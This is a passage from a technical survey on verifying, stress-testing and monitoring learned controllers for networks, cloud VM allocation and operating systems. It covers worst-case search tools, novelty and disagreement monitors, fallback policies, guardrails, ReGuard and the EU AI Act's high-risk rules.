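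Verifying several decisions in a row also requires a model of how the network responds. For Aurora, whiRL requires only that the measurement history shifts by one step, and it allows nearly any new measurement. Because this loose model includes everything the real network could do, proofs based on it also hold for the real network. But the model can also produce failures that would never happen, and it is too loose to prove that Aurora achieves high throughput. A more precise model could support stronger properties, but proofs would not cover any behaviour it left out.

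Some of the proofs apply to altered controllers. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's units with a type their verifier could handle and retrained Aurora, and they removed the randomness from DeepRM's choices. They warn that their negative results depend on how the controllers were trained and that some real systems have hand-written checks to override bad decisions.

A proof also depends on stating the property correctly. Eliyahu and colleagues found a run in which Aurora kept lowering its rate under excellent conditions, while Amir and colleagues report a proof that it must eventually raise its rate under such conditions. These results cannot both be right for the same neural network and property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), a paper on a later verification tool, reports that the whiRL papers had encoded an Aurora property incorrectly and that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake.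 This error may explain the disagreement.

Verification can reveal differences between models that test scores don't show. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some copies failed to slow down, but only when past loss measurements varied by at least a factor of two. Others failed to slow down whenever losses exceeded a certain level. These copies would have scored about the same on a test set drawn from the training conditions.

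### Do the worst cases ever occur?

The workloads these tools find may never occur, in which case fixing them would waste effort and might reduce average performance. The LENS results partly support this concern, since simple limits on demand removed about three-quarters of LMTE's gap and more than four-fifths of Teal's. But the remaining gaps were still far larger than the test results suggested, and realistic limits hardly changed the gap for demand pinning.

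The most relevant evidence comes from *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar et al., 2025), which studies a production allocator that combines DPBFR, the placement rule Microsoft deployed, with predictions of each VM's lifetime and processor use. The paper's tool, SANJESH, extends MetaOpt to rules that depend on such predictions.

SANJESH first searches for the combination of true behaviour and model predictions for 200 VMs that overloads the most servers compared with perfect predictions. The number of errors must stay within a range that is plausible given production data. If a model is right 70% of the time, for example, a range that covers 99.99% of outcomes would allow roughly 115 to 165 correct predictions out of 200. Similar ranges limit how often both models are wrong about the same VM.

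SANJESH then looks for VM requests that would make the real models produce these predictions. The models consist of many deep decision trees, so SANJESH cuts each tree to a few levels and assumes that the removed branches return whichever values best help reach the target prediction. If the cut trees still can't produce that prediction, neither can the full model. Otherwise, SANJESH tests the request it found on the full trees and restores branches where the cut and full trees disagree.

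The table compares the average number of overloaded servers with the number in a standard replay of recorded requests.

| Sequence of requests | Overloaded servers relative to replay |
|---|---|
| Worst sequence found | up to 4 times |
| The same VMs in random order | about 3.5 times |
| Only those VMs that also appear in the records, plus random recorded ones | about 2 times |

The last row is the strongest reply to the objection, because every VM in it resembles one that somebody requested. Of the risky combinations of VM characteristics that SANJESH found, 46% appeared in the production records. This does not mean that 46% of the bad sequences had occurred, because a bad sequence needs many risky VMs close together, and the search can push the models' errors to the edge of several plausible ranges at once. Bostandoost and colleagues do not estimate how often such sequences would occur,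 so an operator cannot calculate the expected harm.

They also simulated drift by changing the relationship between VM characteristics and behaviour for 40% of the data. The worst case became 7% worse for the lifetime model and 3% worse for the processor model. They concluded that operators could safely retrain the processor model weekly instead of daily. But the test compared worst cases, which were already bad, so average performance could still decline noticeably.

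Bad cases are also more likely if users benefit from causing them. This matters less for the allocator that Bostandoost and colleagues studied, because its users are the provider's own services. One customer would also find it hard to produce a particular traffic matrix, because the matrix includes other customers' traffic. An attacker could run a tool like LENS on a copy of the controller, but the differences between the copies of Aurora suggest that a weakness in one copy may not exist in another.

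### Retraining on the cases found

Even an unlikely bad case can be useful if it leads to a better controller, as it did with demand pinning, where engineers could see the cause and change one condition in the rule. For a neural network, the usual proposal is to add the bad inputs to the training data. Alizadeh and colleagues leave this to future work, and Bostandoost and colleagues recommend it but don't report testing it.

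Training for longer may not help. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora's properties throughout its training. The properties that held at the end already held after the first of seven rounds, and the others never held. The researchers suspect that the reward penalized some bad outcomes heavily and others hardly at all. Adding difficult cases can also fail if training still maximizes average performance, as happened in the search for rules that admit language-model requests.

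*Canopy* (2024) uses a verifier while training congestion controllers. The verifier measures how far the controller is from satisfying a property in the worst case, and training reduces that distance while also improving average performance. The resulting controller was much more robust to worst-case measurement noise than Orca, an earlier learned controller, and still performed well on average.

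Retraining changes the model's parameters, so it can introduce new weaknesses while removing old ones. Bostandoost and colleagues suggest requiring every new version to pass a test on the bad cases already found. The test would detect the return of an old weakness, but finding new ones requires another search.

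## Monitoring learned controllers and falling back to simple rules

Searching for bad cases before deployment cannot find them all, so operators also need protection while a controller runs. Limits such as ACC's fixed menu, NILAS's role as a tie-breaker and HELIOS's filter apply to every decision without needing an alarm. A controller with more freedom needs a *monitor*, which watches for signs of trouble, and a *fallback policy*, a simple, trusted rule that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. How well this protects the system depends heavily on which signs the monitor watches for.

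### Three warning signals

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three signals for deciding when to fall back to a simple rule like BBA. It tested them on Pensieve, the video-streaming controller that later performed worse than expected on live traffic.

*Novelty detection* checks whether inputs resemble the training data. Rotman and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a small region containing most of the training data and labels everything outside it unfamiliar. Its inputs were the average and spread of the ten latest connection speeds, tracked over several decisions. When it labeled three inputs in a row unfamiliar, the system switched to the fallback.

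*Policy disagreement* compares five copies of Pensieve that had the same training data but different random starting parameters. Each copy assigns a probability pᵢ(a) to every action a, here a version of the next chunk. If p̄(a) is the average over the copies, the disagreement is

Σ pᵢ(a) · ln(pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)),

where the sum covers all copies and actions. It is zero when all copies agree. If one copy gives two versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 0.74. Rotman and colleagues left out the two copies furthest from the average.

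*Value disagreement* uses five neural networks that each estimate the total future reward of a single copy of Pensieve. The signal is the sum of the estimates' distances from their average. For both kinds of disagreement, the fallback took over when the signal fluctuated too much over several decisions.

To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar connections. On those connections, the monitored versions beat the simple rule but did worse than Pensieve alone, because they sometimes switched to the rule needlessly.

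They then tested 30 mismatched combinations of training and test data, drawn from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial sets of connection speeds. They scored results on a scale where choosing versions at random gets 0 and the simple rule gets 1. Pensieve alone usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0. Each of the three signals improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores, but the average with policy disagreement was still below 0. Its median was slightly higher than those of the other two signals, so a few severe failures must have pulled its average down. Novelty detection had the highest average and the least severe worst score, while value disagreement had the highest single score.

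Rotman and colleagues suspect that policy disagreement failed because several different policies can be equally good. The copies then disagree even on familiar connections, and a threshold high enough to allow for this disagreement also misses real problems. The value networks avoid this because they all evaluate the same policy.

Novelty detection took about 0.5 milliseconds per decision, and the other two signals took 3 to 4 milliseconds. All three are fast enough for video streaming or traffic engineering, but far too slow for a network card that must make each decision within 2 microseconds.

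### SOL: checks on data, model and outcome

A controller can also fail on a familiar workload, for example when a sensor breaks or the model gets no processor time. SOL, the framework by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, therefore splits each learning agent into a model, which makes predictions, and an *actuator*, which acts on them. They run in separate loops, so the actuator can still take a safe action when the model stalls. Every prediction has an expiry time, and developers must write a check for each stage. The table shows tests of these checks on the agent that speeds up processors.

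| Injected failure | Safeguard | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are impossible values | Discard readings outside the valid range | Performance 17% lower | No loss |
| The model always picks the highest speed, though the workload cannot benefit | Ignore the model when speeding up brings less reward than normal speed should | Power up 268% | Power up 18% |
| A prediction arrives 30 seconds late, after the workload has gone idle | Return to normal speed after 5 seconds | Power up 36% | Power up 3% |

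While the second safeguard is active, the model keeps learning, and its predictions count again once they are good enough.

A final check measures the outcome directly, whatever the model predicted. Wang and colleagues describe it as a last line of defence that often reacts only after performance has suffered. They demonstrated this with an agent that moves rarely used data to slower, cheaper memory while aiming to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to be hard to learn, the agent met its target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. When the model was inaccurate for a while, the outcome check alone took several minutes to restore the target. The check on the model's accuracy kept the agent from missing the target by switching to cautious default predictions.

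Another agent lends a VM's idle processor cores to other work. When the VM uses all its cores, the records don't capture how many more it needed, so a model trained on them underestimates demand. The allocator that learns from crowded hosts has a similar problem. The VM's slowest requests took up to 40% longer when the agent learned from these records, but well below 10% longer when it discarded them.

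All these tests ran on a single server, with failures that Wang and colleagues chose and injected. Every check except the one on outcomes might miss an unexpected failure. At the time, none of the 77 management agents on Azure's servers learned on the server, although the researchers thought 35% of them could benefit from doing so.

### Guardrails: a property and an action

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that SOL ties each check to one learned controller, while a property such as fair treatment of all programs may depend on several. They propose *guardrails*, which pair a property the system should have with an action to take when it no longer holds. Developers would write guardrails in a short notation, and a compiler would turn them into monitors inside the operating system's kernel.

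| What it concerns | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | A long run of unfamiliar inputs may call for retraining |
| Outputs | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Noisy measurements should not upset a congestion controller |
| Outputs | Decisions are legal | A program gets no more memory than is available |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A learned cache rule beats random eviction |
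| Behaviour | The model gains more than it costs to run | Decisions arrive quickly enough to be worth having |
| Behaviour | The system is fair and no task waits forever | Scheduling delays stay within bounds |

Together these cover illegal, poor and late decisions. Saxena and colleagues also define four actions. REPORT records the violation for engineers. REPLACE swaps the learned policy for a trusted one. RETRAIN starts training on newer data, but this takes too long to help immediately, and a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly. DEPRIORITIZE frees resources by lowering the priority of some tasks or ending them, a drastic step for cases where no fallback would help.

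One experiment added a guardrail to LinnOS, which predicts whether a storage drive will answer a request quickly. If the model predicts "slow", the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy. If it wrongly predicts "fast", the request has to wait at a slow drive. The guardrail checks the rate of these wrong "fast" predictions once a second and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. During the test, the rate passed this limit and the guardrail turned the model off, after which average latency fell below that of LinnOS without the guardrail. The published evidence is a single graph, and the guardrail has no rule for turning the model back on.

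### A guardrail for a job scheduler

The same notation can express a guardrail for a hypothetical cluster in which a learned scheduler manages 90% of the machines and a simple rule manages the rest. The cluster assigns jobs to the two groups at random, in proportion to each group's size.

```
guardrail scheduler-quality {
  trigger: {
    TIMER(start_time, 60e9)       // every 60 seconds
  },
  rule: {
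    LOAD(wait_learned) <= 1.2 * LOAD(wait_simple)
    LOAD(longest_wait) <= 1800    // seconds
  },
  action: {
    REPORT(learned_next_job, cluster_state, waiting_jobs)
    REPLACE(learned_next_job, simple_next_job)
  }
}
```

LOAD reads a figure that other parts of the system keep up to date. The first two figures are each group's average waiting time for jobs that arrived in the last ten minutes, including jobs that are still waiting. If the averages are 50 seconds under the learned scheduler and 60 under the simple rule, the limit is 72 seconds, 1.2 times the rule's average, and there is no alarm. In a busy hour the averages might rise to 300 and 290 seconds. The limit would then be 348 seconds, so there would still be no alarm. A fixed limit of 72 seconds would have triggered a switch to a rule that was hardly better. If the learned scheduler's average reaches 400 seconds while the rule's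 stays at 290, the simple rule takes over everywhere.

The ratio gives a rough measure of the performance gap on live traffic. The second condition catches a large job that the learned scheduler keeps postponing, which would soon drop out of the ten-minute average. However, if the learned scheduler is 20% better than the rule, using the rule on a tenth of the machines for comparison loses about two percentage points of that gain.

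### Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless

An alarm about unfamiliar inputs is useful only if those inputs lead to bad results. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a standard control task in which a small neural network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass so that the cart and pole moved in ways that were rare or absent in training. The network still worked well in many of these settings. On average, changing the pole's mass did little harm, while stronger gravity did more harm.

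Lin and colleagues therefore monitor safety directly. The cart is safe while the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety margin is

min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|),

and the monitor predicts its lowest value over the coming steps. The equivalent for the scheduler above would be to predict how close the longest wait will come to 30 minutes.

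Such a prediction can itself be wrong on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues deal with this through *adaptive conformal prediction*, which surrounds each prediction with a range that should miss the true value in only a share δ of cases. After each outcome, the monitor adjusts its working error rate:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it did not. A lower δₜ makes the next range wider. With δ = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.9 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.1, so one miss for every nine hits leaves it unchanged. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from δ by at most

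(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

however the data change. If δ₁ is also 10%, this equals 91/T, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 after 10,000.

The guarantee holds for any workload, but only on average over the long run. With these numbers, the range can miss a dozen times in a row after a sudden change before it is wide enough to include everything. For a traffic controller that makes a decision every five minutes, that means an hour of unreliable warnings when they matter most. Lin and colleagues tested the method on predicting car collisions, where new measurements arrive much faster.

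### Missed alarms and false alarms

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how well detectors of unfamiliar inputs prevent harm. They trained a simulated robot arm to carry a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the task in five ways, with 100 runs each, and counted the runs in which the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. The fallback was to stop moving.

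| Change | Box reached the target | Box fell | Falls that stopping in time would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Ball instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box already moving | 44 | 68 | 27 |

When the box started near the edge of the table, the arm still succeeded in 89 runs. A monitor that stopped the arm at every unfamiliar position would have prevented 11 falls, but also most of the successes.

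Haider and colleagues compared three detectors, first by the usual measure of how well their scores separate changed runs from normal ones. All three averaged about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough for the fallback to prevent a fall. By this standard, the detectors caught between 52% and 65% of the falls on average and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed none. An operator who chose a detector by the usual measure would have expected far better protection.

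False alarms cost an operator part of the gain from learning. Suppose the learned controller beats the fallback by g in ordinary conditions and does worse by h in harmful ones, which make up a share u of the time. If the monitor gives control to the fallback during a share d of the harmful time and a share f of the rest, it improves average performance only if

u · d · h > (1 − u) · f · g.

With a gain of 20%, a loss of 60%, harmful conditions 1% of the time and d = 65%, the left side is 0.39%, so f must be below about 2%. An operator may accept more false alarms than that, because a single severe failure can do more harm than its effect on the average suggests.

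Developers often set the monitor's threshold so that 99% of familiar inputs count as familiar. For a scheduler that decides once a second, the monitor would then raise 864 false alarms a day. If it waits for three alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector did, the number drops to about one every 12 days, assuming successive alarms are independent. The actual number would be higher because workloads in a real cluster are similar from one second to the next, so successive alarms are not independent. Waiting also delays every genuine alarm by two decisions, or ten minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes.

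### Late alarms and the state the fallback inherits

An alarm is too late if the fallback can no longer prevent the harm. In the robot tests, the arm had to stop an average of 10 to 20 time steps before a fall to prevent it, depending on the change. When the box was already moving, stopping prevented fewer than half of the falls, probably because a stopped arm cannot keep a moving box on the table.

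The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) estimates whether a walking robot can still avoid a fall, and switches to a separate balancing policy if the estimate is unfavorable or too uncertain. Under the strongest disturbances tested, confident predictions of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground.

For a job scheduler, a similar test is whether the fallback could still clear the queue in time. A backlog shrinks at the rate μ − λ, the cluster's capacity minus the arrival rate, so an operator who wants to clear any backlog within a time H needs the alarm before it reaches

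H · (μ − λ).

Suppose the cluster can finish ten jobs a minute and the operator allows 30 minutes to clear a backlog. The alarm must come before the backlog reaches 60 jobs if eight jobs arrive each minute, but before it reaches 15 if 9.5 arrive. A fixed limit of 60 would raise the alarm far too late in the busy hour, while a limit of 15 would cause needless alarms the rest of the time.

A VM allocator's mistakes last longer than a queue does. A fallback rule can place new VMs well, but the misplaced ones stay on the wrong hosts until they end or the operator moves them. Because an alarm mostly prevents further damage, limits on each decision are more useful than a monitor.

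The fallback also has to work well under the conditions that made the learned controller fail. Doing nothing is safe for the agent that speeds up processors, because normal speed is harmless, but a scheduler that does nothing lets the queue grow. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) describes tests in which DeepRM, the learned job scheduler, and Tetris*, a hand-written heuristic, received outdated information. When Tetris* fell back on doing nothing, its performance kept getting worse as the delay increased. It still performed competently with first fit as its fallback, and the difference between the two schedulers at the main delay tested shrank by about 63%, so much of DeepRM's apparent robustness came from the poor fallback in Tetris*.

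### Switching back and forth

A working fallback removes the symptoms that triggered it, so the system can switch back to the faulty controller too early. Suppose the queue grows by ten jobs a minute under the learned controller and shrinks by five a minute under the fallback. If the system switches whenever the queue crosses 100 jobs in either direction, it will switch at almost every check. If it instead waits until the queue has fallen to 20 before restoring the learned controller, the queue will grow for 8 minutes and then shrink for 16. This 24-minute cycle is slower, but it still repeats 1,800 times in 30 days.

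The operator could instead double the waiting time after each failure, starting at an hour. A controller that always failed would then get about ten attempts in a month. But a controller that has recovered may go unused for days.

It is better to test the controller before putting it back in charge. SOL can do this because its models make predictions, and later measurements often show whether a prediction was right even if the system didn't act on it. A policy that chooses actions directly is harder to test this way, because the operator can't see what its unused decisions would have led to. The operator would have to try it on a small group of machines first.

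Guardrails can also work against each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system swings between the two. For example, a fairness guardrail might install a rule that lengthens the average wait, and a waiting-time guardrail might then remove that rule. The researchers leave this problem to future work.

### Correcting single decisions

ReGuard, a system by Hè and colleagues, keeps the learned controller running and corrects individual decisions in states known to be risky, rather than switching to a fallback. It searches for network conditions in which the controller performs much worse than it could, then compares the controller's decisions with those of the heuristic that did best under the same conditions. From these comparisons it learns short rules that make the controller's decisions more or less aggressive. When no rule applies,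 the controller's decision is used unchanged.

For the load balancer Park, the search found a stream of jobs in which Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers, while a heuristic called Least Completion Time sent 81.1% of them to fast ones. One learned rule marks a decision as risky if the new job is in the smallest quarter, load is uneven with extra work on a particular slow server, and a particular fast server would still be lightly loaded after taking the job. Other rules then determine which servers Park may choose from.

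The first set of rules closed 79% of the gap for Park and 80% for the congestion controller Sage. Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures of the protected controllers and relearned the rules. After three rounds, the average gap the search found had fallen from 33.5% to 2.4% for Park and from 63.8% to 3.8% for Sage. The rules also slightly improved performance on normal traffic. Retraining on difficult cases worsened it, and in the worst case made Sage's gap on normal traffic 15 times as large. With the rules, Sage used at most 50% of the 10 milliseconds it has for each decision, up from 41%.

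ReGuard's rules react to patterns that led to poor results before, so they should cause fewer false alarms than novelty detection. They also worked on difficult conditions that other search methods had found, which suggests that they correct general weaknesses. But a new kind of failure may match no rule, and ReGuard cannot recognize a failure if all its heuristics perform equally badly.

Sage ran in Linux's real networking software over emulated links, and Park ran in a simulator. There appears to be no published test from 2026 of such guardrails on customer traffic in a datacenter. The SIGOPS article, from the wider project behind Saxena and colleagues' proposal, still lists monitors inside the kernel as a research direction.

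### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on providers and users of *high-risk* AI systems. Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud and datacenter services.

A learned scheduler is high-risk under this entry only if it is a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A VM allocator that saves capacity fits neither part of this description, because it protects nothing physical and a cloud cannot run without some way of placing VMs.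 The recital also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a packet classifier in a firewall is probably excluded too.

The exclusion may not cover every optimizer. Recitals only guide interpretation, and the definition in Article 3 also covers any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A learned controller for a datacenter's cooling could meet that definition if a fault might start a fire. So might a traffic controller on a network that carries emergency calls.

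Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. A fallback policy fits that description. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III.
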